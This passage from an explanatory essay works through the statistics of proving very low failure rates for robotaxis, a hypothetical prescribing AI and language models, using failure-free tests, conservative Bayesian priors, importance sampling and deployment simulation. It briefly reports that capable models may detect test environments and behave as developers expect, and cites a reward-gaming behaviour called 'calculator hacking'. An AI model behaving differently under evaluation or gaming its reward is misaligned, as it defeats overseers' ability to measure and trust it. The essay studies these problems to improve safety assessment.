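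Extrapolation saves so little because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give failure data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, they estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

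These models also usually assume that each repair works or that bad repairs average out, and an assessor of a safety-critical system cannot rely on either assumption.

### Systems that testers can run quickly

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system acts rarely and testers can run it much faster than real use would, testing can demonstrate even very low failure rates per hour. The expected testing time until the first failure is

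R × K × t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour of real use, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the tolerated failure probability for the whole mission. With R at a tenth of a second and the same target as before, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. At one input a minute the figure is 1,900 years, at one an hour 32 years, at one a day 1.3 years and at one a month 16 days. A failure-free test at 95% confidence would take three times as long in each case.

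They did not expect the exception to help much. Engineers cannot choose how often a flight control system receives inputs, and systems that act rarely usually need longer to process each input. Testers must also check whether each output is correct, which can take far longer than producing it.

The exception matters more for AI that handles separate cases, such as the prescribing AI, for which each patient is a new case. A developer can run thousands of these cases at once on copies of the software. If an authority tolerates one dangerous order in 10,000 prescriptions, the developer needs 30,000 failure-free cases. At ten seconds per case, a single copy finishes them in three and a half days. But if a doctor takes five minutes to judge each order, the review takes 2,500 hours, about a year and a half of one doctor's working time. A limit of one in a million would take 3 million cases and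 about 150 doctor-years. Obtaining realistic cases and judging the answers therefore account for most of the cost.

A limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> per prescription may still be too lax for a busy service, since a million prescriptions a year would include up to 100 dangerous orders. But an authority could feasibly require a demonstration that a system meets it. Such a demonstration would be harder for the runway network. Computers could replay recorded landings quickly, but someone would first have to record 3 billion of them.

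Faster computers have widened this exception since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective on their 1993 paper, accept that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible, but add that the main doubts then shift to the test equipment and the method of deciding whether an answer is right. They also explain that other authors often mistakenly cite the 1993 paper for a fixed limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> or 10<sup>-5</sup> failures per demand, when it argued that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

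### How far a robotaxi would have to drive

This exception doesn't apply to cars on real roads, where a mile of evidence takes a mile of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances involved in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. They used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is almost the same as the 2025 rate. By the failure-free formula, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

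A stricter benchmark requires a longer test. By a rough estimate, the death rate for careful American drivers is 0.49 to 0.83 per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive between 360 and 610 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe.

Even the figure of 275 million assumes that no one dies during the test. A car that is safer than a human driver will still sometimes kill someone, and a single death would fail it. A system whose true failure rate is a fraction f of the tolerated rate has a 0.05<sup>f</sup> chance of passing a failure-free test at 95% confidence. A robotaxi 20% safer than human drivers (f = 0.8) would pass only 9% of the time. One that is ten times safer would pass 74% of the time, and a car would need to be about 13 times safer to have an 80% chance. An authority that required a failure-free test would therefore reject most cars that are moderately safer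 than human drivers.

Assessors can allow some failures if they run a longer test. At 95% confidence, the required length rises from 3.0/p with no failures to 4.7/p with one, 6.3/p with two and 7.8/p with three. They have to fix the permitted number in advance. If they plan for none but extend the test to 4.7/p whenever they see one failure, and pass the system if it doesn't fail again, a system exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

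Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a car's death rate to within 20%. That requires observing (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

To show that a car is safer than human drivers, the test has to detect the difference between two rates. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

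n = λ<sub>1</sub> × ((z<sub>C</sub> + z<sub>B</sub>) / (λ<sub>0</sub> − λ<sub>1</sub>))<sup>2</sup>

where λ<sub>0</sub> is the human rate, λ<sub>1</sub> is the car's true rate, z<sub>C</sub> is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z<sub>B</sub> depends on the power, the chance that the test will detect a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer, the answer is 5 billion miles at 50% power. That is a poor test, since it would miss a real improvement half the time. At 80% power, for which z<sub>B</sub> is 0.842, the distance is 11 billion miles. This is about 40 times the failure-free figure and would take the fleet of 100 cars around 500 years. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are far harder to detect. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

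| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be 20% below the human rate, at 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

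Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. The times they give depend on the small fleet they assumed. With 5,000 cars, the failure-free distance would take three months to drive and the 11 billion miles about ten years. Companies can also gather miles in paid service, but only after the cars have been allowed on the road.

The columns for injuries and crashes show fewer test miles, because frequent events provide more evidence per mile. An authority could ask for a demonstration on injuries and infer that deaths will also be rare, but that inference would need a separate argument, since a machine might have few minor crashes and an unusual share of severe ones. Injury rates are also harder to compare, because people do not report every injury to the police. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true human rate is nearer 103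 injuries per 100 million miles than the reported 77. A robotaxi company that records every injury would therefore look worse than it should when compared with the reported rate.

### The cost of a loose bound

The amount of testing also depends on which statistical formula the assessor uses. Levy and Perl want the developer to calculate the number of samples in advance, and for a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> at 99% confidence they propose Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality covers the average of n independent measurements that all lie between 0 and 1. The probability that this average falls below the true average by ε or more is at most e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives

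n = ln(1/(1 − C)) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>)

With ε = 10<sup>-9</sup> and C = 99%, n is 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> test cases. The failure-free formula gives 4.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> for the same limit and confidence, 500 million times fewer. At a million cases a second, a computer would finish the shorter test in 77 minutes and the longer one in 73,000 years.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests here because it holds for any measurement between 0 and 1, including a coin toss, whose results vary as much as possible. The results of a system that almost never fails hardly vary, which is why the failure-free formula requires fewer tests. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1/(2p) times as many tests as that formula, which is 50 times as many at p = 0.01, and the ratio grows as the limit becomes stricter.

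Levy and Perl use it because the failure-free formula applies only to passes and failures, while their method gives each sampled image a score between 0 and 1 for how well the network withstands small disturbances, and then averages the scores. But Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how much the scores vary, would need on the order of 1/p samples if they varied very little.

A larger difficulty is the accuracy of the scores. For each image, the method runs a limited number of disturbed copies through the network, fits a normal curve to the network's confidence in its best wrong answer, and calculates the probability of failure from the tail of the curve. Levy and Perl cite checks against exact calculations, in which the error was under 1% for small collision-avoidance networks and 0.17 percentage points for a language model with typing errors in its input. This is accurate enough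 to estimate a failure rate of several percent, but 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10<sup>-9</sup>, so the checks do not support a claim at that level. Their case study of an automatic emergency brake describes the steps of certification but reports no measured failure rate, and it leaves full validation to future work.

### Drawing the tests from real use

A correct formula still gives a misleading answer if the tests differ from real use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an existing operating system for a critical function and has logs of about 10<sup>8</sup> failure-free hours, far more than the standard's third safety integrity level requires. They warn that these hours count only if the inputs in the new application have exactly the same distribution as those in the logs, not just a similar one.

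One example concerns software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's logs contain no such episodes, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal use. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will stop performing its critical function, even if the logs suggested it was reliable. In another example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors jammed those signals, the program soon stopped working properly.

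No AI system in public use could meet the standard of identical inputs, but a weaker version is still useful. Suppose the tests leave out a group that makes up a share q of real cases. The system might fail on every case in that group, so no amount of testing on other cases can support a claimed failure rate below q. To claim a failure rate of 10<sup>-4</sup> for the prescribing AI, a developer would have to show that fewer than one in 10,000 patients are unlike any in the test set.

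Tests designed to find faults do not provide a failure rate either, because they overrepresent difficult cases. Littlewood describes this problem at Sizewell B, where the tests before licensing were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands, so assessors had to use judgment to combine them with other evidence. They accepted a rate of 10<sup>-3</sup> instead of the 10<sup>-4</sup> originally required, and a new review of the plant's safety analysis showed that this was enough. The same limitation applies to attempts to provoke bad behaviour in AI models. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, reports OpenAI's view that such audits do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

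An AI model may also behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI's researchers say that more capable models detect signs of an artificial test environment and adjust their behaviour to what the developers expect.

### Independent tests

The formulas also require that one result not affect the probability of the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures may cluster. Similar inputs tend to arrive together, as when a car drives through the same storm for an hour. A first failure can corrupt the software's memory and cause others. Conditions can also get steadily harder during a run.

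The model uses x, the overall probability of failure per test, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent, and if it is larger, failures come in bursts. A failure-free run of tests then has to be about 1/(1 − λ) times as long as it would be if the tests were independent. If nine in ten failures are followed by another, the average burst contains ten failures, and the run must be ten times as long. The same number of failures falls into a tenth as many bursts, so a bad system is more likely to pass because the whole run falls between bursts.

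If an assessor doubts that tests are independent, additional successes can eventually lower confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and who needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Every success raises confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor thinks the results might be positively correlated, confidence rises at first but eventually falls as the failure-free run grows. A very long run without failure might mean that the system is excellent, but it could also mean that the tests were too easy or that the checking missed failures.

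Salako and Zhao's result is a worst case, the lowest confidence consistent with the few beliefs the assessor has stated, and an assessor who knows more may be entitled to more confidence. For software simple enough that it might contain no faults, confidence also levels off instead of falling. An assessor who is 70% sure the software is fault-free and gives a 10% probability to positive correlation can reach at most about 87% confidence. For a self-driving car, a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because they rule out the possibility that every test was bound to have the same outcome as the one before.

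Testers can make their tests more nearly independent by choosing the right unit to count as one test. A reactor protection system returns to the same starting state after each demand, so each demand can be a separate test. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything that a program with memory receives between two resets as a single input. For a robotaxi, the unit might be a whole trip instead of a mile, and for an AI agent that remembers earlier conversations, it might be the agent's whole history with a customer. These larger units leave far fewer tests.

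Repeating the same cases has a similar weakness, since five runs of one case provide less evidence than one run each of five new cases. Testers still have to sample runs as well as cases, because results vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks, with randomness in word choice switched off where possible. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

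The size of the benchmarks matters too. One had 165 tasks, and even a perfect score on a fair sample of that size would show only that the failure rate is below 1.8% at 95% confidence. The other had 26 usable tasks, so a perfect score under the same conditions would show only that the rate is below 11%.

### An unchanged system and a reliable checker

The failure rate must also stay constant while testers accumulate evidence, which is difficult when the system is updated often. If a robotaxi company releases new software every month and counts only the miles driven by the current version, a fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour accumulates 1.8 million miles per release. If no one dies in that distance, the company has shown only that its death rate is no higher than about 150 times the human rate. An agent's environment can also change while the model stays the same.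 Rabanser and colleagues mention databases that move to new systems and software interfaces that change their formats, and recommend repeating tests over time for this reason.

Finally, Ladkin and Littlewood require reviewers to notice every failure, including those that another fault has hidden. If reviewers catch only a share d of the failures at random, the required number of tests rises from 3/p to 3/(d × p), so catching half of them doubles the number of tests. If they never recognise one kind of failure, such as a drug interaction unknown to the reviewing doctors, no number of tests will reveal it.

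A reviewer who wrongly rejects one sound prescription in 1,000 will also produce about 30 false failures in a test of 30,000, and each will need a second opinion. Benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answers in the marking key.

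Testers can measure how well the doctors catch dangerous orders by hiding some known ones among the prescriptions. If the doctors catch 90 of 100, d is about 0.9 and the test needs about 33,000 cases instead of 30,000. The estimate covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant.

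## Reducing the testing with earlier evidence and simulation

An applicant usually has some evidence before testing begins. Its engineers may have reviewed the design, run simulations and operated an earlier version, but the failure-free formula does not account for any of this work. An assessor can include it by stating how much confidence it justifies and combining that with the test results. Testers can also concentrate their tests where they know a system is likely to fail.

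### Why a full prior is hard to justify

Bayesian inference normally starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Few assessors have beliefs that detailed. An engineer may have good reason to think that a robotaxi is much safer than a human driver, but no basis for saying how likely its death rate is to lie between two and three per billion miles. Assessors therefore often choose a standard curve for convenience, and that choice can decide the result when a test produces no failures.

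*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares two prior distributions for a robotaxi's death rate. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the robotaxi needs about 275 million miles without a death to support 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers, the same as RAND's classical figure. With the Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests and which gives more weight to very low rates, it needs about 176 million. The difference of about 100 million miles comes entirely from the choice of prior, since neither prior contains any information about the car.

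### Stating one belief and assuming the worst about the rest

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires much less of the assessor, who might state only that they are 90% sure the failure rate is at or below some goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the system after the test.

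In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, ε is the developer's engineering goal, θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets it, and p is the higher rate that the test is meant to rule out. For a failure-free test, the worst prior puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε, the highest rate that meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. A far more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test, so a car barely over p is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

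After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

c = θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

For small rates, the number of miles needed to reach confidence c is therefore

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate of 1.09 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per mile and the goal, ε, at a hundredth of it. With θ = 90% and c = 95%, the fraction in the brackets is 2.11 and its logarithm is 0.747. Dividing by 1.079 × 10<sup>-8</sup> gives 69 million miles. As a check, the chance of driving 69 million miles without a death is 99.2% for a car at the goal rate and 47% for a car at the human rate. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 90% and 10% gives 0.893 and 0.047, and the first is 95% of their sum.

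With θ = 10%, the fraction is 171, its logarithm is 5.14, and the test takes 476 million miles. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 70% | 194 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
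| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at even odds that the reliability claim is true needs almost exactly the classical 275 million miles, while one who starts at 95% already has the required confidence and needs no test. The road test only has to raise confidence from the starting level to 95%, so a claim that needs few miles depends mostly on the argument for the prior.

The assessor's confidence in the goal matters more than how ambitious the goal is. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is only ten times safer than human drivers needs 76 million miles, and one who is 90% sure that it is twice as safe needs 137 million. Both need fewer miles than an assessor who is 80% sure that it is a hundred times safer. A developer may therefore reduce testing more with a strong argument for a modest goal than with a weak argument for an ambitious one.

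The same prior belief can also support predictions about future use. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that a system will get through a given amount of future use without failing. For the robotaxi, with a 90% prior and 69 million miles driven without a death, their formula gives at least a 97% chance of another 69 million miles without one. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no idea of the failure rate, would put the chance at 50%.

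The worst prior for this claim is different, however, in that its second point lies at a rate calculated from the formula rather than just above p. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one kind of claim to assess another produces overly optimistic results. An assessor therefore has to specify the claim before choosing the prior.

### What a conservative prior cannot do

No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal ε, because the assessor's belief is compatible with a rate of exactly ε. Claiming a rate p slightly above the goal also takes many miles, since the required mileage n grows without limit as p approaches ε. With a 90% prior, the method needs more miles than the classical test for any claimed rate less than about a third above the goal.

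A single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The increase is due to a floor the assessor has also stated, a death rate too low for any car to beat because a tyre or engine can always fail. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10<sup>-15</sup> deaths per mile. The floor has no effect if there are no deaths in the test. After a death, the worst prior moves the favourable 90% from the goal down to the floor. A car that good would almost never have killed anyone, so the death counts about ten million times more heavily against the favourable belief than against the unfavourable one.

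The mileage required after a death therefore depends greatly on the floor, which had seemed not to matter. With a floor of 10<sup>-12</sup>, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. Even if the assessor were certain that the car was no better than the goal, the requirement would be nearly 500 million miles. A classical test that allowed for one death in advance would take 435 million. The difference grows with more deaths. For a car that has had 43 deaths and is claimed to be 20% safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues calculate 79 billion miles with the conservative method and 6.4 billion with a uniform prior. An assessor could reduce these totals by justifying one more belief, such as a limit on the probability that the car is extraordinarily safe. Salako and Zhao find that the requirement rises further when one failure directly follows another.

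Justifying the 90% is harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of dangerous faults. But a road record cannot show that an earlier car met a goal of 1.09 × 10<sup>-10</sup> deaths per mile, since that would take 27 billion miles without a death. For a car, the evidence would have to come mainly from something easier to verify than the driving software, such as a simple monitor that can stop the vehicle. Zhao and colleagues accept that supporting priors this strong needs further research.

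The evidence behind the prior must also be separate from the test. If the assessor based the 90% on a company's first 50 million miles, those miles cannot also count towards the 69 million test miles.

### A new version or a new city

The basic method assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues extend it to a company that has driven 69 million miles without a death in version A and wants approval for version B, or has driven them in one city and wants to expand to another. The assessor keeps the 90% belief about A and adds a second belief, that B is probably no worse than A. The aim is still 95% confidence that B is at least as safe as human drivers.

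If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, the miles driven with A count in full and B needs no testing. If they are 99% sure, B needs 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it needs 177 million by the formula (Zhao and colleagues give around 170 million). The last figure looks absurd, since A needed only 69 million, and an assessor might reasonably ask why they should not discard the evidence from A and test B from scratch.

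The assessor is 90% sure that A meets the goal and 80% sure that B is no worse than A. In the worst case, the 10% doubt and the 20% doubt do not overlap, which leaves 70% confidence that B meets the goal. Starting from 70%, B would need 194 million miles, so A's record reduces the requirement by 17 million miles.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Lowest prior confidence that B meets the goal | Miles for B without using A's record | Miles for B after 69 million with A |
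|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 89% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 70% | 194 million | 177 million |

A's record saves so little testing in the last row because it bears on only one of the two doubts. It makes it less likely that A and B are both dangerous. But in the worst case, the 20% doubt is that A is nearly perfect and B is just over the limit, and A's clean record is very likely if that is true. Past about 360 million miles, further driving with A increases the miles that B needs. At best, B still needs about 160 million miles.

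If the assessor is 99% sure that B is no worse than A, by contrast, 93 million miles with A would be enough to approve B without any testing. The formula allows this only when that confidence is above about 95.5%. For a company that updates its software every month, the argument that an update has not made the car worse may therefore help more than a longer record for the old version, whatever the law requires the company to submit. That argument is hard to make for a retrained network, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of steady improvement is not enough to support it, since the latest change may have made the car worse.

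### Sampling rare failures on purpose

If testers suspect that some cases are more dangerous than others, they can test those cases more often and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 takes a medicine that interacts badly with common drugs, and that a prescribing AI gives a dangerous order to 5% of these patients and to one in 100,000 of the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.00001, or about 6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per prescription. The testers know the mix of patients but not the two failure rates.

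1. They choose a test mix that is half interaction patients and half others, 5,000 of each.
2. They run all 10,000 cases and have doctors judge the orders. They can expect about 250 dangerous orders among the interaction patients and, 95% of the time, none among the others.
3. They give each failure a weight, the share of such cases in real use divided by their share in the test. The weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for an interaction patient and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for any other.
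4. They add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of tests: 250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

With 10,000 patients drawn at random, the testers would probably have seen one failure or none. They would have needed about 4 million random patients to see 250 failures.

The estimate is a little low because no ordinary patient received a dangerous order. If one had, that patient's weight of 1.998 would have raised the estimate to 2.5 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, four times the true rate. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a single run can miss failures that the testers did not expect. It is also better at estimating a failure rate than at proving that the rate is below a limit. Finding no failures in 5,000 ordinary patients shows only that the rate among such patients is below 6 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, so this test would not demonstrate an overall rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>.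 To do that, the developer would need more ordinary cases or other evidence that the AI handles them well.

If case x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, a failure on x has a weight of p(x)/q(x). The test must give some probability to every case on which the system could fail. The ideal test would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in real use, but designing it would require already knowing the failure rate.

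In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this to the answers a language model might give to a single query. They first make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. On 313 harmful queries and five small open models, estimates from 1,000 sampled answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

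The comparison with 10,000 answers cannot confirm rates far below 10<sup>-4</sup>, although some estimates are below 10<sup>-6</sup>. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside certifier could use it only with the developer's cooperation. Another model judges which answers are harmful, and it can make mistakes.

Angell and colleagues also found that the failure rate for one query poorly predicts the rate in use. They had another model reword each query in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one query, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> to 0.19 after rewording. A certifier would therefore need a representative sample of the ways people word their queries, and many answers to each.

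### Searching for the failures

Testers do not always know in advance which cases are dangerous. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use a method that identifies them during the test. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered heavily. On one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, came from versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

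One program for estimating failure rates starts by sampling versions of a problem evenly. It then finds which names and numbers appear in the failures, makes those more likely in the next round, and repeats. Finally, it estimates the failure rate by importance sampling, mixing in some draws from the original distribution so that no weight becomes very large. At best, this needed 156 times fewer model runs than even sampling to reach the same precision. The reduction was larger when the model answered each problem several times and took a majority vote, since voting removes random slips and leaves the errors the model makes repeatedly. Two models that were both over 99.9% accurate on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

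The search can improve only by using the failures it finds. If a round produces none, the next round uses the same distribution. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to measure, and despite the paper's title, the rates they estimated were mostly between 10<sup>-3</sup> and 10<sup>-4</sup> per problem. A system that is already close to a strict safety target might produce no failures for such a search to use.

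Testers can estimate the probability of a rare failure with fewer tests if they can measure how close each result comes to failing. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) test a sample of prompts, keep the fraction with the worst results, generate similar prompts, and repeat until some results cross the limit that counts as failure. They estimate the probability of failure by multiplying the fractions kept at each stage by the fraction of final prompts that cross the limit. If each stage kept the worst 10%, and after four stages 30% of the prompts crossed the limit, the estimate would be 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.3 = 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

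Using as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often 12 language models produced extremely long answers and how often ten of them produced repetitive ones. Their prompts come from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into words, so every model faces the same distribution of prompts. They warn that the probabilities are reference measures and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method could suit a robotaxi, for which the distance to the nearest pedestrian measures how close a trip came to disaster. It suits the prescribing AI less well, because a dangerous order may not be preceded by nearly dangerous ones.

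Testers can speed up driving simulation by making other road users behave dangerously more often than real ones do, then correcting for the difference. If simulated pedestrians step into the road 1,000 times as often as real ones, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at the moments when it mattered most, and reported that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The correction requires knowing how often real pedestrians step out. If they do so three times as often as the testers assumed, the true crash rate from this cause is three times the estimate, however many miles the simulator runs.

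### Extrapolating from small tests of language models

A developer may also want to forecast failures that its tests were too small to produce. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured the probability that each test query would produce a given harmful output, even if the model nearly always refused. The highest probability among the queries tends to rise as the number of queries grows, and they found that this rise follows a regular curve. They fitted the curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to the scale of a large deployment.

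In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10<sup>-6</sup> and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>-5</sup>. The exponent has been multiplied by 5/6. Multiplying by 5/6 twice more gives 10<sup>-4.2</sup> for 10,000 queries and 10<sup>-3.5</sup>, or about one in 3,000, for 100,000.

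Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then ran the larger sets to check. For the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were very far off. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

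A developer deciding where to look for problems can tolerate these errors, but they are large for a certificate. If an authority tolerated a probability of 10<sup>-4</sup>, a forecast of 10<sup>-5</sup> would leave a real chance that the system exceeds the limit. The curve is based on only ten queries and may change shape beyond them. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. The test queries also came from the same source as the deployment queries, whereas people who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail.

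### How simulator error limits the claim

Simulation and extrapolation assume that the test resembles real use. The best way to check is to publish a prediction, release the system and compare the prediction with what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a new one. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. Across four releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

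Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate in use. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. But across all 20 behaviours, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming that each rate had not changed since the previous model. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

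Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools the model could use. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfectly reproduced environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to OpenAI's other pre-release checks, and an error of this size is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

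An assessor can allow for such an error by requiring a lower failure rate in simulation. If the rate in use could be 21 times the simulated rate, then to support a claim of 10<sup>-4</sup> per prescription, the simulated rate must be shown to be below about 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. That takes 630,000 failure-free cases instead of 30,000, which is still affordable if doctors do not have to review every order. However, 21 is only the largest error in 20 comparisons. Even if those 20 behaviours were a fair sample, a new one would have about a 1 in 21 chance of a larger error, and running more simulations would not reduce that chance.

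The same comparison is harder for cars. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. The simulated total far exceeds the 275 million miles of the failure-free test, but it counts as evidence only if simulated crashes happen as often as real ones. A company can compare rates of hard braking or minor collisions, which are common enough to measure on the road, but before release it has too few road miles to compare death rates. It therefore has to argue separately that a simulator that matches the real rate of minor collisions also matches the rate of fatal ones.

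Hazards missing from a simulator limit the claim, just as cases missing from a test set do. If a simulator omits a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles, its results cannot support a claim of fewer than 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per mile, which is nine times the human rate.

Companies testing cars in California have had to report disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. These reports are among the most widely published road data, but they are of little help in checking a simulator. Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate does not measure safety. Nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and both driver and software can miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention and take over less often when they should. A falling rate could therefore come from safer software or from less careful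 supervision.

Doubts of this kind should reduce the confidence an assessor takes from a simulation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in guidance written for the UK's defence research laboratory, recommend writing each doubt into the safety argument as a "defeater", a reason a claim might not hold, and answering it with evidence. They note that there is no settled way to calculate how much the remaining doubt should reduce confidence, and that the judgment will often be qualitative.

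With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can calculate how far simulation could shorten the robotaxi's road test. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the simulator is accurate and, if it is, 95% sure that the car meets its goal. If they assume that the car misses its goal when the simulator is inaccurate, their prior confidence in the car is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, and the road test takes 108 million miles. Further simulation could make them almost certain that the car meets its goal if the simulator is accurate, but their prior confidence would still not exceed 90%, so the car would need at least 69 million miles on real roads. To shorten the test further, the company would have to improve the evidence that the simulator is accurate, or find evidence for the car's safety that does not depend on the simulator.

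## What redundancy can and cannot prove

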